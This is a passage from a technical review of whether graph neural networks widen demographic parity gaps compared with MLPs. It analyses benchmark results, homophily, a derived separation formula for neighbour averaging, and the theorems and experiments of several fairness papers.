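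A milder form of the problem affects German, where 70% of clients are good credit risks. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the MLP rated roughly 92% of clients as good and the GCN roughly 72%. If a model rates only 8% of clients as bad, its ΔSP can't exceed about 27 points, even if all of those clients belong to the smaller group, so the MLP could not have matched the GCN's gap of 36.7 points. The GCN's gap is still very large, but part of the difference between the models comes from how many clients each rated as good.

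The comparison is cleaner on Bail, where neither model predicted the same outcome for everyone and the MLP was more accurate than the GCN (88.1% against 84.5%). The GCN's ΔSP of 7.4 is also close to the 8.5 that Lin and colleagues found. However, ΔEO hardly differed between the models (4.4 for the MLP and 4.3 for the GCN), so the wider gap appears only in ΔSP.

### Small test sets

The MLP's ΔSP on NBA was 6.0 in one paper, 4.0 in another and 22.4 in the third. The MLP doesn't use the edges, so they can't explain this spread. The most likely reason is the small number of players. A test set with a quarter of the data has only about 27 overseas players, and choosing different players for it would typically shift the measured gap by about 11 points (one standard error, if a model predicts a high salary for about half of the players).

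The margins that papers report with their results don't seem to include this uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues give a margin of only 1.9 points for their 22.4. The results would have varied much more if each of the five runs had used a new random test set, so the runs probably shared one set of players. In that case, the margin reflects differences in training, such as the random starting weights, and greatly understates the full uncertainty. Comparing two models on the same players removes some of the noise, but not enough to interpret a difference of one or two points.

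Pokec's usable sample is also small. In *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, Sasaki (2025) counts only 6,728 users in the full Pokec-z sample with both a known label and a known region, about a tenth of the total. If half of them were used for testing, the test set would have about 3,400 users and the standard error of ΔSP would be just under two points. Dai and Wang's six-point difference is much larger than that, but the differences in the two later papers are not.

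### Does the gap grow with homophily?

The comparisons so far address only the mildest version of the claim. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing (2025)* makes the stronger claim that the risk of bias increases as nodes have fewer ties to the other group. If so, the GCN's excess gap should be largest on the most homophilous graphs. The next table tests this with Qian and colleagues' results, the only one of the three sets of results that covers all six datasets. The third column is the chance-corrected homophily calculated earlier.

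| Dataset | Sensitive homophily | Share of possible excess | Change in ΔSP, MLP to GCN | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.96 | 0.74 | +9.2 | −3.3 |
| Pokec-n | 0.96 | 0.89 | +1.3 | +2.7 |
| Pokec-z | 0.95 | 0.90 | +2.0 | +4.2 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.54 | +29.4 | +0.2 |
| NBA | 0.73 | 0.32 | −2.0 | +4.7 |
| Bail | 0.52 | 0.04 | +6.7 | −3.6 |

Homophily and the change in ΔSP show no visible relationship. Their rank correlation is 0.14, or −0.09 with the chance-corrected figures, on a scale from −1 (one list is the reverse of the other) to 1 (both lists have the same order). Qian and colleagues did not calculate these correlations, but both follow from the table.

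This is weak evidence against the claim because it comes from only six graphs. With so few, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a fairly strong relationship. The graphs also differ in much besides homophily, and the results for Credit and German have the problems described above.

Bail is more informative than the correlation. Its edges are barely related to race, yet the GCN's ΔSP was 6.7 points larger than the MLP's. A GCN can therefore have a larger gap than an MLP without an overall surplus of same-group edges. Homophily could still have an effect on other graphs, or in parts of Bail where edges may follow race more closely than average.

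The social graphs alone seem to support the claim better. In all three papers, NBA has the lowest homophily and the smallest difference between GCN and MLP. But the two Pokec samples come from the same network, so this compares only two networks, Pokec and NBA, and the NBA results are the noisiest of all.

### Reading the group from a model's representations

ΔSP depends on a cut-off and on how many people a model puts in the positive class. One way to avoid this dependence is to examine the model's internals. Lin and colleagues trained a two-layer MLP and a two-layer GCN to predict the labels in Pokec-z, without giving either network the users' region. The networks had the same layer sizes and non-linear function, and differed only in message passing.

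Once the models performed at their best, Lin and colleagues froze the first layer of each, so that its weights could no longer change. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict each user's region from the frozen layer's output. If the classifier does well, that output contains information about region. They present the results in a chart without exact figures.

The classifier assigned every user to the larger region when it used the MLP's representations, even users in the smaller region whose friends all lived there. It was much more accurate with the GCN's representations for users whose friends mostly came from the smaller region. Lin and colleagues conclude that message passing amplifies bias by gathering information about the group from the neighbourhood.

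The test is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion, because the models differed only in message passing and the GCN's representation bias was clearly higher. It doesn't show that the MLP's representations contained no information about region. Everyone was assigned to the larger group, which is another case where all the estimates fall on one side of a cut-off, and a measure such as AUC might have revealed a faint signal.

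This test isn't enough to establish the second half, because a representation can contain information that the next layer ignores. For example, a model could represent region clearly and still predict working field from hobbies alone, in which case ΔSP would be no larger than before. Lin and colleagues found a ΔSP of 8.9 for the GCN on Pokec-z, but the embedding test doesn't show how much of that gap came from the information about region. The test also covers only one dataset, which has very high homophily, so it can't show whether less homophilous edges would have revealed less.

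### Larger graphs of family ties

Sasaki built three more graphs from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, which are knowledge graphs that store facts as links between people, places and things. In Sasaki's graphs, the nodes are people and the edges are relationships such as parent and child or siblings. For YAGO and DBpedia, the task is to distinguish people in politics, government, education and academia from those in arts and entertainment, and the sensitive attribute is whether someone is from a Western country. For Wikidata, the task is to identify politicians, and the sensitive attribute is gender.

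The benchmark covers eight training methods, most of them designed to reduce bias, along with four kinds of GNN and three rules for when to stop training. The table below shows two of the combinations, neither of which uses a fairness method. One is a GCN with a stopping rule that maximises accuracy. The other is H2GCN, a GNN for graphs whose edges often join unlike nodes, with a rule that also rewards small gaps. The true gap is the difference between the groups' actual rates of positive labels, calculated from Sasaki's counts.

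| Graph | Sensitive homophily as printed | Label homophily as printed | True gap | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, H2GCN | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, H2GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 0.87 | 0.97 | 2.1 | 24.4 | 7.3 | 69.9 | 58.9 |
| DBpedia | 0.64 | 0.97 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 54.9 | 52.9 |
| Wikidata | 0.80 | 0.44 | 55.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 |

The most striking result is on YAGO, where Western and non-Western people are almost equally likely to belong to the positive class, but the GCN's predictions for the two groups differ by 24 points. The model can't have copied that gap from the labels. It may have come from the edges or the features. Sasaki did not test an MLP, which would have helped to tell them apart.

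The homophily figures in Sasaki's table are hard to trust because the sensitive and label columns appear to be swapped. The table gives the smaller Pokec samples a sensitive homophily of 0.58 and 0.59 and a label homophily of 0.96 and 0.95, but other papers report a sensitive homophily of about 0.95. The Wikidata figures also seem to be swapped. Their label homophily of 0.44 is below the chance level of 0.56, which would mean that relatives share an occupation less often than strangers do. A value of 0.44 makes more sense for gender, because marriages and many parent-child ties join a man and a woman.

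If the columns are the wrong way round for all three graphs, sensitive homophily is 0.97 in YAGO and DBpedia and 0.44 in Wikidata, so the GCN's gap is smallest on the least homophilous graph, as the claim predicts. With the printed figures, Wikidata has higher homophily than DBpedia but a much smaller gap.

Neither reading gives a fair test, because the GCN hardly worked on two of the graphs. In Wikidata, 66.8% of the labelled people are politicians, and the GCN's accuracy was 67.1%. It probably labelled nearly everyone a politician, which would keep ΔSP close to zero whatever the edges were like. In DBpedia, the GCN was less accurate than always guessing the more common label, which would be right 61% of the time.

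H2GCN's smaller gaps are much more likely to come from the stopping rule, which changed along with the model, than from H2GCN's design. Sasaki estimated that, on the knowledge graphs, the kind of GNN accounted for 4% of the variation in ΔSP, the stopping rule for 47% and the training method for the remaining 49%. Accuracy on YAGO also fell by 11 points when the model and stopping rule changed.

### Accuracy changes too

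A GCN and an MLP rarely have the same accuracy, which makes their ΔSP values hard to compare. When true rates differ between groups, a model that predicts the labels better will often have a wider ΔSP for that reason alone. Across all the combinations Sasaki tested, the correlation between accuracy and ΔSP was 0.88 on YAGO, 0.84 on DBpedia and 0.67 on Wikidata. It was much weaker on the older datasets, at 0.38 on the smaller Pokec-n sample and −0.33 on the full one.

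Comparisons of bias can be misleading when accuracy also changes. On Wikidata, FairSIN, a method meant to reduce bias, raised the GCN's ΔSP from 2.0 to 21.1 and its accuracy from 67.1% to 73.0%. The plain GCN had looked fair because it barely distinguished between people, and FairSIN's gap is still much smaller than the true 56-point difference between men and women.

Some of the GCN's wider gap on Pokec could have the same cause, since the GCN was up to 7.4 points more accurate than the MLP. An experiment by Guo and colleagues hints at this. They removed the features of some Pokec-z users and replaced them with the average of their neighbours' features before training a GCN. With half the users affected, accuracy was 66.4%, close to an MLP's, and ΔSP was only 0.1. If averaging over neighbours always widened the gap, this extra round of averaging should have widened it further. But the results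 are erratic, with a ΔSP of 2.0 when 30% of users were affected and 0.6 when 80% were, and removing the features may also have removed information about region.

Accuracy does not explain every difference, however, since on Bail the GCN was less accurate than the MLP and still had a wider ΔSP. A fairer comparison would match the models on accuracy and on the share of people they put in the positive class. Jiang and colleagues took a step towards this by training MLPs and several GNNs with penalties of different strengths on the gap, then plotting accuracy against ΔSP for each model. The curves differed considerably between GNNs, even though they all used the same edges.

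Replacing a GCN with an MLP removes every edge, including those that join different groups. Even a perfectly matched comparison could therefore show only that using the graph widens the gap, not that same-group edges are responsible.

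## How averaging over neighbours separates the groups

Several papers have proposed that same-group edges could widen the gap between groups through averaging, which makes people with similar neighbours more alike. If most ties stay inside a group, its members move towards the group's average, and the individual differences that had obscured the difference between groups shrink. A short calculation shows when this happens and how strong the effect is.

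### The separation formula

Suppose there are two groups of equal size and one feature, such as years in the current job. The group means are D apart, and individual values vary around each mean with standard deviation σ. The ratio D/σ, called the separation, determines how well the feature reveals a person's group. If the values follow a normal distribution and the separation is 0.5, guessing the group with the nearer mean is right 60% of the time. With a separation of 2, it is right 84% of the time.

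Now each person's value becomes the average of their own value and those of d neighbours, a share ε of whom are in that person's group.

1. A member of group A averages 1 + dε values from A and d(1 − ε) values from B. The new mean of A is therefore [(1 + dε)μ_A + d(1 − ε)μ_B] / (1 + d), where μ_A and μ_B are the old means.
2. The new mean of B has the same form with the groups swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives a new distance of D(1 + d(2ε − 1)) / (1 + d).
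3. Averaging 1 + d independent values divides the standard deviation by √(1 + d).
4. Dividing the new distance by the new standard deviation gives the new separation:

new separation = old separation × (1 + d(2ε − 1)) / √(1 + d)

The table applies the formula to ten neighbours and a starting separation of 0.5. The last column is the largest statistical parity gap, in percentage points, that any classifier could produce from this value alone.

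| Sensitive homophily | Distance between means | Standard deviation | Separation | Correct guesses of group | Largest possible ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.05 | × −0.73 | × 0.30 | × −2.4 | 73% | 45 |
| 0.50 | × 0.09 | × 0.30 | × 0.30 | 53% | 6 |
| 0.62 | × 0.31 | × 0.30 | × 1.0 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.95 | × 0.91 | × 0.30 | × 3.0 | 77% | 55 |

The distance between the means shrinks in every row. At a homophily of 0.95 the groups become easier to tell apart only because the spread within each group shrinks much faster.

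The formula assumes that each person has the expected mix of neighbours. In practice, some people with ten neighbours would have ten from their own group and others eight. If each neighbour's group is an independent draw, this variation adds D²dε(1 − ε) / (1 + d)² to the variance. With ten neighbours and a starting separation of 0.5, that raises the standard deviation by at most 3%. With a starting separation of 2, it raises the standard deviation by 8% at a homophily of 0.95 and by 38% at 0.5. The formula therefore overstates the new separation when the features already reveal the group clearly.

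### When averaging exposes the group

Homophily has to pass a threshold before averaging amplifies a group difference. Setting the factor in the formula to 1 gives

ε = 1/2 + 1 / (2(√(1 + d) + 1))

which is 0.71 for one neighbour, 0.62 for ten and 0.55 for a hundred. If people have ten neighbours and 58% of their ties stay inside the group, averaging makes the group harder to read, even though same-group ties are in the majority.

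Very low homophily also exposes the group. With ten neighbours, this begins below a homophily of 0.28. At 0.05 the factor is −2.4, and the minus sign means that the groups have swapped places. Members of A now have values typical of B, and vice versa, which is just as informative to a classifier. *Estimating Fair Graphs from Graph-Stationary Data* (2025) similarly treats a graph as fair if half of its edges cross between groups, and as unfair when that share approaches 0 or 1. In the formula, the group difference disappears at a homophily slightly below one half (0.45 for ten neighbours), because people's own values also count towards their averages.

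Averaging over neighbours multiplies the group difference already in the features, so it can't create a difference where the features have none. Experiments that set feature bias and edge bias separately can test this prediction. Edges could still carry group information by other routes, such as the DeepWalk inputs in Dai and Wang's experiment, which described a person's position in the network directly.

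It also assumes that members of both groups have the same number of ties. Unequal numbers of ties can create a gap in outcomes without homophily. Suppose the two groups have the same mean, but members of one have 20 neighbours and members of the other have 5. Averaging narrows the first group's spread more. If a model then approves everyone whose average is at least half a standard deviation, measured before averaging, above the mean, it approves 1% of the first group and 11% of the second.

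### The theorem of Jiang and colleagues

Jiang and colleagues analysed the same mechanism in a more general setting. Their random graphs have n nodes, a density ρ (the probability that two nodes share an edge), a sensitive homophily ε and a share c of nodes in one group. These settings determine the probability p of an edge between two members of the same group and the probability q of an edge between members of different groups:

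p = ρε / (c² + (1 − c)²)

q = ρ(1 − ε) / (2c(1 − c))

Within each group, the features follow a normal distribution. The groups have different means but the same covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

The paper defines representation bias as the mutual information between features and group, meaning how much the features reveal about the group. For two equal groups it runs from 0 (nothing) to ln 2 (everything). Mutual information has no simple formula for this kind of data, so Jiang and colleagues used an upper bound:

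−(1 − c) ln[(1 − c) + c·exp(−K₁₂)] − c ln[c + (1 − c)·exp(−K₂₁)]

K₁₂ and K₂₁ are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much one distribution differs from another. Before averaging, both equal S²/2, where S is the separation. For groups of equal size, the bound is then ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−S²/2)), which increases with S.

The theorem states that averaging raises this bound if

(ν₁ − ν₂)² min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1

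The definitions printed with the theorem contain misprints, including a denominator ζ₀ that the paper never defines. The correct terms follow from the same steps as above. If group 1 has n₁ = (1 − c)n members and group 2 has n₂ = cn,

ζ₁ = 1 + (n₁ − 1)p + n₂q

ζ₂ = 1 + (n₂ − 1)p + n₁q

ν₁ = (1 + (n₁ − 1)p) / ζ₁

ν₂ = n₁q / ζ₂

Here ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the expected numbers of values averaged by a member of group 1 and group 2, including the member's own. Group 1's mean has weight ν₁ in the averages of group 1 and ν₂ in those of group 2. Averaging therefore multiplies the difference between the group means by ν₁ − ν₂ and divides the variance by ζ₁ in group 1 and ζ₂ in group 2. For equal groups, the left side of the condition is the square of the separation factor. Because of the square, very low homophily can also satisfy the condition, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that only sufficiently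 high homophily increases bias.

The same arithmetic had appeared a year earlier as an argument in favour of GNNs. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, studied graphs with two classes of nodes. Averaging brought the class means closer together by a factor of (p − q)/(p + q), which equals 2ε − 1 for equal classes, and divided the variance by roughly the number of neighbours. A straight line could then separate classes whose means were closer together than it could without averaging, by a factor of about the square root of the number of neighbours. They also warned that averaging can do harm when the edges are noisy and the features are not. The calculation applies to any attribute correlated with both the edges and the features, so averaging can expose a sensitive group in the same way as a class.

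### Size, density and balance

Jiang and colleagues also predict a larger increase in bias when a graph has more nodes, more edges per pair of nodes or groups closer in size. Size and density matter because they determine how many neighbours each node has. Doubling the nodes at a fixed density doubles the number of neighbours, but if a social network grows while people keep the same number of friends, the formula's result hardly changes. More neighbours don't always mean more bias. Going from 10 neighbours to 100 raises the separation factor from 3.0 to 9.1 at a homophily of 0.95, but lowers it from 0.30 to 0.10 at a homophily of 0.5.

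The balance of group sizes matters largely because it changes the chance level. With ten neighbours on average and a homophily of 0.95, the left side of the condition is 9.1 for a 50:50 split, far above the threshold of 1, but only 0.90 for a 90:10 split. In the 90:10 case, the chance level is 0.82, and members of the smaller group average 3.7 ties, 2.5 of them to the larger group. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so no prediction follows from the theorem when the split is 90:10.

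The square root of the left side gives a rough separation factor for real graphs. Calculated from each graph's homophily, group sizes and average number of neighbours, it is about 3.2 for Pokec-z, 1.5 for NBA and 0.4 for Bail. Because Bail's factor is below 1, averaging should make race harder to infer there. Either something else explains the GCN's larger ΔSP on Bail, or the formula fails because Bail's edges depend on its features.

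### The synthetic test

Jiang and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial graphs. In the main setting, each graph had 10,000 nodes and a density of 0.001, so each node had about ten neighbours. The groups were equal in size, and each node had two features with a variance of 1. The group means were (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are 1.41 apart. They varied the homophily of the graphs and measured how much averaging changed the statistical parity gap.

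Higher homophily, more nodes, higher density and more equal groups generally led to a larger increase in the gap. In this setting, the formula implies that the best guess of a node's group would be right 76% of the time before averaging. After averaging, it would be right about 98% of the time at a homophily of 0.95 and less than 60% of the time at 0.5.

This confirms the algebra, but it is weak evidence about real networks because the artificial data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design. The description of the test includes no label or classifier, so it is unclear how the features became predictions. A second test was meant to cover groups with different covariance matrices, but as printed it changes the matrix for both groups together, so they still share one. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) is a later version of the work. Its main text still announces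 a synthetic test of homophily but contains neither the test nor the theorem.

### Two other accounts

*FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures leakage by conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a person's group that remains once their representation is known. Lower entropy means more leakage. The theorem replaces entropy with a simpler linear function that scores how well a representation fits each group. If the true group scores higher than the wrong one by m on average, the features leak the group.

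In their version of message passing, each person's own value is added to the average of their neighbours' values. A same-group neighbour raises the true group's lead by m on average, and a neighbour from the other group lowers it by m. The expected lead after message passing is therefore

m(1 + ε − (1 − ε)) = 2εm

The average lead grows whenever more than half of the neighbours belong to the same group. As in the separation formula, the effect depends on 2ε − 1 and disappears if m is zero. The threshold is lower partly because the theorem covers only the average lead, not the spread. With the spread included, the separation factor becomes 2ε / √(1 + 1/d), and the threshold for ten neighbours is 0.52.

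The rest of the difference comes from weighting. Yang and colleagues give a person's own value as much weight as all the neighbours' values together, whereas a plain average with ten neighbours gives it one eleventh of the total weight. Under Yang and colleagues' weighting, at a homophily of 0.05, neighbours from the other group nearly cancel the person's own value. The separation factor is about 0.1, so low homophily hides the group instead of exposing it. Models that handle heterophily also treat a node's own features differently from its neighbours', so the plain-average formula may not apply to them.

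Yang and colleagues' method, FairSIN, uses this cancellation deliberately. It adds estimated features of neighbours from the other group, weighted by δ, which changes the lead to (1 − δ)m. They warn that too large a δ leaks the group in the opposite direction. The separation formula gives the same reversal for a homophily of 0.05.

Yang and colleagues also trained a predictor of the sensitive attribute on features before and after message passing. Message passing increased the average probability that the predictor gave to the true group, both for the original features and for those adjusted to hide the group. Yang and colleagues applied averaging directly to the features, whereas Lin and colleagues had earlier tested a trained GCN. The newer test is therefore better evidence that averaging alone can expose the group, but Yang and colleagues did not vary homophily and so could not locate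 a threshold.

Lin and colleagues propose a theory with no threshold. They define bias as the inverse of the average squared distance between people's representations and the centre of their group. Averaging reduces this distance, so bias always rises. But the argument treats the group centres as fixed because the weights in each average add up to one. Such weights don't keep the centres fixed when edges cross between groups. The theory also assumes that edges form independently of group. In that case, with ten neighbours per person, averaging leaves the centres of two equal-sized groups only 9% as far apart as before. The theory has no threshold because it accounts for the shrinking spread within groups but not the shrinking distance between them.

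Their proposed remedy fits the separation formula better. They show that the groups' centres coincide if every node averages over the same mix of groups, counting itself. For groups of equal size, the formula gives zero separation exactly when this condition holds.

### Where the assumptions fail

Averaging removes individual differences quickly only if neighbours' values are independent within each group. Friends often resemble each other in ways other than group, such as age or schooling. If the individual differences of a person and their ten neighbours have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 52% of its original value instead of 30%. The separation factor at a homophily of 0.95 then falls from 3.0 to 1.7, and the threshold rises from 0.62 to 0.74. In similarity graphs, the linking rule itself creates such a correlation.

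The ten loan applicants from the first section also depart from the model because their ties are not independent of their years in the job. With four neighbours on average and a homophily of 0.80, the distance between the group means should shrink by about a third, but this dependence makes it grow from 0.75 to 1.07 years. Such errors tend to cancel out in large random graphs, but real networks can have systematic patterns that don't cancel out.

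Edges also may not form independently of one another. Yang and colleagues found that users in Pokec-z have an average of 0.9 neighbours from the other region, but 42,783 of the 67,797 users have none. The formula for a typical user therefore describes few users well. Jiang and colleagues treat each group's averaged features as normally distributed, but if the mix of neighbours varies from person to person, those features follow a blend of several normal distributions.

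For equal groups with normal features and equal spread, the mutual information rises with the separation, so their conclusion holds, even though a rise in their upper bound wouldn't prove it alone. The bound is less reliable as an estimate of how large the mutual information is. When the features reveal little about the group, it is about twice the true value.

The theorem covers only one round of linear averaging. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues analyse many rounds by comparing them to heat spreading through the graph. Differences between neighbours fade quickly, while patterns that change little from neighbour to neighbour fade slowly. In a homophilous graph, group membership is one of these slow patterns, so it can outlast most other information. If there are no ties between the groups, their averages never converge. If ties connect all parts of the graph, enough rounds of averaging eventually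 erase all differences, including the one between groups.

The formula also assumes a fixed set of features, whereas a GNN's learned weights can discard a feature that reveals the group or make it more prominent.

### From representations to predictions

Representation bias sets only an upper limit on how biased predictions can be. In the table above, a homophily of 0.95 allows a ΔSP of up to 55 points. To reach that limit, a model would have to classify people by the averaged feature and put its cut-off halfway between the group means.

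*FairProp* makes the role of the classifier explicit with a bound for node classification with two classes. The difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities is at most

(‖W‖δ + 2v) / (2√2)

where δ is the distance between the groups' mean representations, W is the matrix of weights in the output layer and ‖W‖ its size. The last term, v, is the spread of the output layer's scores within a group, taking the group with the larger spread. If the weights stay the same, averaging reduces both δ and v in the simple model, so the bound falls at every level of homophily.

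This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues' claim that a smaller spread makes bias worse, but averaging can increase bias in the predictions if training enlarges the classifier's weights to make up for the smaller spread. After averaging over ten neighbours, the weights would have to be 3.3 times as large to restore the original spread of the scores. At a homophily of 0.95, those larger weights would also make the group difference in the scores 3.0 times as large as before averaging. When a model predicts a number instead of a class, its output layer is linear, so the bound that *FairProp* derives for this case has no spread term.

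*FairProp*'s bound applies to probabilities, whereas ΔSP compares decisions between groups, which also depend on the cut-off. If a model gives everyone in one group a probability of 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49, the average probabilities differ by 2 points, but a cut-off of 0.5 produces a ΔSP of 100 points. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the averages differ by 30 points, but ΔSP is zero because both groups are above the cut-off. For this reason, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues consider the step from probabilities to decisions difficult, and sometimes impossible, to analyse, and they base their theory on probabilities.

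None of these results shows that a trained GNN will use the group signal that averaging exposes. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the labelled nodes, and using the group signal reduces those errors only if a person's group helps to predict their label.

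## When group and label overlap

ΔSP can widen because a GNN uses the group signal or because it becomes more accurate. If edges tend to connect people with the same label, as when people with steady jobs befriend each other, they help a GNN predict who will repay a loan. Its ΔSP then moves towards the base-rate gap, the difference between the groups' true repayment rates.

*One Fits All* (2024), which proposes a GNN meant to be fair for several sensitive attributes at once, also separates these two pathways. In its causal diagram, one pathway runs from the group to the graph and produces sensitive homophily. The other is the correlation between group and label, which often comes from discrimination in society.

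### How accuracy widens the gap

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, write a group's rate of positive predictions as

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Here p is the group's base rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the model recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it wrongly predicts as positive. If both rates are the same in the two groups, subtracting one group's q from the other's gives

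ΔSP = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

In their invented example, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay a mortgage on time. A model with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones, a gap of 9 points. The gap would be 19 points for a better model, with rates of 90% and 10%, and 23 points for a perfect one. This gap, ΔSP, grows as the model improves, even though none of these models treats equally reliable people differently.

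This applies to decisions, not to average scores. A model is calibrated if, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to be positive, and the same holds for every other score. The average score in each group then equals the group's base rate, however accurate the model is. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) uses this to show that calibrated scores can't have equal averages across groups when base rates differ.

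### Seven new datasets

After criticizing the standard datasets, Qian and colleagues introduced seven new ones. Two are artificial (Syn-1 and Syn-2), three are edited versions of existing datasets (German, Bail and Credit), and two come from Twitter (Sport and Occupation). The next table compares an MLP with a GCN on each. The base-rate gaps come from the published group counts. The "equal-error ΔSP" is an estimate of what the GCN's ΔSP would be if its TPR and FPR were the same in both groups. It is calculated from the GCN's accuracy and F1 score.

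| Dataset | Base-rate gap | ΔSP, MLP → GCN | Equal-error ΔSP, GCN | ΔEO, MLP → GCN | Accuracy, MLP → GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 85.5 | 30.4 → 81.1 | 77 | 9.0 → 3.5 | 66.9 → 95.2 |
| Occupation | 33.5 | 21.4 → 25.2 | 18 | 13.1 → 16.0 | 78.6 → 81.7 |
| Syn-1 | 0.7 | 1.8 → 11.0 | under 1 | 4.4 → 10.4 | 78.8 → 87.0 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 | 10.5 → 22.0 | 7 | 7.6 → 24.1 | 71.0 → 79.0 |
| New German | 7.5 | 7.3 → 24.5 | 3 | 3.3 → 6.2 | 71.4 → 82.1 |
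| New Bail | 7.5 | 0.8 → 10.0 | 6 | 4.4 → 4.5 | 88.1 → 92.2 |
| New Credit | 5.6 | 2.3 → 16.9 | 4 | 1.8 → 24.3 | 76.9 → 82.6 |

ΔSP rises on all seven graphs. In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) define disparity amplification as a gap in predictions that exceeds the true gap between the groups. If the labels are correct, the GCN amplifies disparity on the five graphs whose edges Qian and colleagues generated or edited, but not on the two graphs of real Twitter ties, where its ΔSP stays below the base-rate gap.

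### Sport and Occupation

The 3,508 nodes in Sport are players from the NBA (basketball) and MLB (baseball). An edge means one player follows another, and the features summarise five of each player's tweets. The task is to predict a player's sport, and the sensitive attribute is race. Of the 1,763 White players, 1,627 play baseball (92%), compared with 118 of the 1,745 Black players (7%).

The GCN's higher accuracy accounts for nearly all of the rise in ΔSP, which makes it look almost three times as biased as the MLP. A perfect classifier would have an even larger ΔSP, of 85.5 points. If error rates were equal across groups, ΔSP would be about 29 for the MLP and about 77 for the GCN. ΔEO, which here compares only baseball players, fell from 9.0 for the MLP to 3.5 for the GCN.

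The edges in Sport mostly connect players with the same label. Label homophily is 0.95 and sensitive homophily is 0.83, both against a chance level of 0.50. Because most players in each sport are of the same race, sensitive homophily would still be between 0.82 and 0.84 if players chose whom to follow by sport alone. The racial homophily in this graph is therefore almost entirely a by-product of sport.

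Guessing a player's sport from race alone would be right 93% of the time, so a model could be highly accurate by relying on race. The GCN can't have relied on race alone, because it would then have misclassified every Black baseball player and had a ΔEO of 100. It may still have used race to some extent, since its published scores imply that it misclassified roughly 30% of White basketball players as baseball players, but only about 5% of Black ones. These estimates are rough because they assume that the test set has the same mix of players as the whole dataset, and a test set with a quarter of the players would include only about 34 White basketball players.

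Forcing ΔSP to zero on Sport would make the model nearly useless for at least one group of players. By the bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 85.5 points, so at least one group's would be about 43% or more. FairGNN, Dai and Wang's fairness method, reduced ΔSP only from 81.1 to 78.5.

The Occupation dataset covers 6,951 Twitter users who work in computer science or psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute. About 49% of the men and 16% of the women are in computer science. The GCN's ΔSP was 3.8 points wider than the MLP's. Greater accuracy with equal error rates for men and women would have widened it by 3.7 points.

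On Occupation, unlike on Sport, a substantial part of the gap comes from unequal errors. Both models' ΔSP is nearly 7 points wider than equal error rates would produce. The MLP has this excess without using any edges, so the users' tweets must be enough to cause it. ΔEO rose by 3.0 points, but it varied by 2.6 points between runs for the MLP and 1.8 for the GCN, so the rise is weak evidence that the edges made the errors more unequal.

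### Ten types of edge

The base-rate gap can't explain the result on Syn-1. Each combination of group and label has about a quarter of the graph's 5,000 nodes, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of less than one point. The MLP's ΔSP was 1.8, but the GCN's was 11.0.

Qian and colleagues explain such gaps using ten types of edge, classified by the cells they join. In their framework, an edge raises the GCN's accuracy for the cells at both ends if its nodes have the same label, and lowers it if they don't. In the table, (s, y) denotes a cell, and each percentage is the probability of an edge between any two nodes of the types listed.

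| Type | Cells joined | Effect on their accuracy | Syn-1 | Syn-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | (0,0) and (0,0) | raises | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| E2 | (0,1) and (0,1) | raises | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| E3 | (1,0) and (1,0) | raises | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| E4 | (1,1) and (1,1) | raises | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| E5 | (0,0) and (1,0) | raises | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E6 | (0,1) and (1,1) | raises | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E7 | (0,0) and (0,1) | lowers | 0.2 | 0.3 |
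| E8 | (1,0) and (1,1) | lowers | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| E9 | (0,1) and (1,0) | lowers | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| E10 | (0,0) and (1,1) | lowers | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Same-group edges appear in both halves of this list. Those that join people who share both group and label (E1 to E4) help, but those that join people who share only their group (E7 and E8) do harm. Sensitive homophily counts all six types the same way.

In Syn-1, edges are most common inside cells (0,0) and (1,1). Multiplying each probability by the cell size gives the expected number of neighbours. The accuracy figures come from Qian and colleagues.

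| Cell in Syn-1 | Neighbours with same label | Neighbours with other label | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 12.5 | 5.0 | 81.9 | 95.4 |
| (0,1) | 7.5 | 3.75 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| (1,0) | 7.5 | 3.75 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| (1,1) | 10.0 | 5.0 | 76.3 | 92.3 |

The GCN was 13.5 points more accurate than the MLP in cell (0,0) and 16 points more accurate in (1,1), but hardly better in the other two. It therefore correctly rejects more negative people in group 0 and correctly accepts more positive people in group 1, and both changes raise group 1's rate of positive predictions relative to group 0's. With cells of equal size,

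ΔSP = ½ |(a₁₁ − a₀₁) + (a₀₀ − a₁₀)|

where a₀₁ is the accuracy in cell (0,1), and so on. This gives 13.5 points for the GCN. The published 11.0 is lower, probably because the cells weren't exactly equal in the test set.

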